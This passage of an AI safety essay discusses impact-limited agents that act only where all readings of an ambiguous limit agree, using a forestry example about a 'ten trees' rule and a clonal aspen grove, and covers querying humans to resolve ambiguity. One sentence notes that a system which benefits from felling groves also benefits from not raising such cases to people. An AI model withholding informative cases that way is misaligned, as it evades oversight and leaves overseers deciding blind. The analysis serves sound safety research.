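An agent that acts only where all plausible maps agree gives up some useful actions for safety. Naiff and Goel propose the same policy for disagreements between people. They would treat an act as high-impact if it is high-impact in anyone's view. They argue that this is easier than combining people's values, since people who disagree about whether an invasion is good will still agree that it is a large event. In the forestry case, the policy gives up little. Of the four readings of "ten trees" in the first section, the count of trunks rules out clearing the grove, and the net loss of standing trunks rules out the herbicide, since the dead stems will eventually fall.

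Adding maps rules out more useful actions. If each map independently rules out 10% of them, four maps leave 66% (0.9⁴), twenty leave 12% and fifty leave 0.5%. Real maps overlap in what they rule out, so the loss would usually be smaller. Holding back can also be unsafe. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car that will crash if it does nothing as it enters a bend. And if the company mainly cared about one ancient tree that none of the maps mentions, felling it could be acceptable under every map.

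Asking people can reduce this loss quickly. If each question rules out half the remaining maps and the answers are reliable, five questions are enough to pick one map out of twenty. Before felling anything, the system could search its new model for informative cases and show a forester the eleven stems with their shared roots. This depends on the system raising such cases, and a system that gains from felling groves also gains from not asking about them. Some cases may also be hard for people to judge if they rest on distinctions that people have never drawn, as some of AlphaZero's plans may.

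The company may also find that it has no answer. If nobody there had heard of clonal aspen when they wrote "at most ten trees", they never decided how the limit applies to a grove, so examining the old model or old records won't reveal an answer. The forester then has to extend the limit, and can do so by asking what it was for. The living roots may matter most if the company wanted to prevent erosion, but the trunks matter most if it wanted to keep the view.
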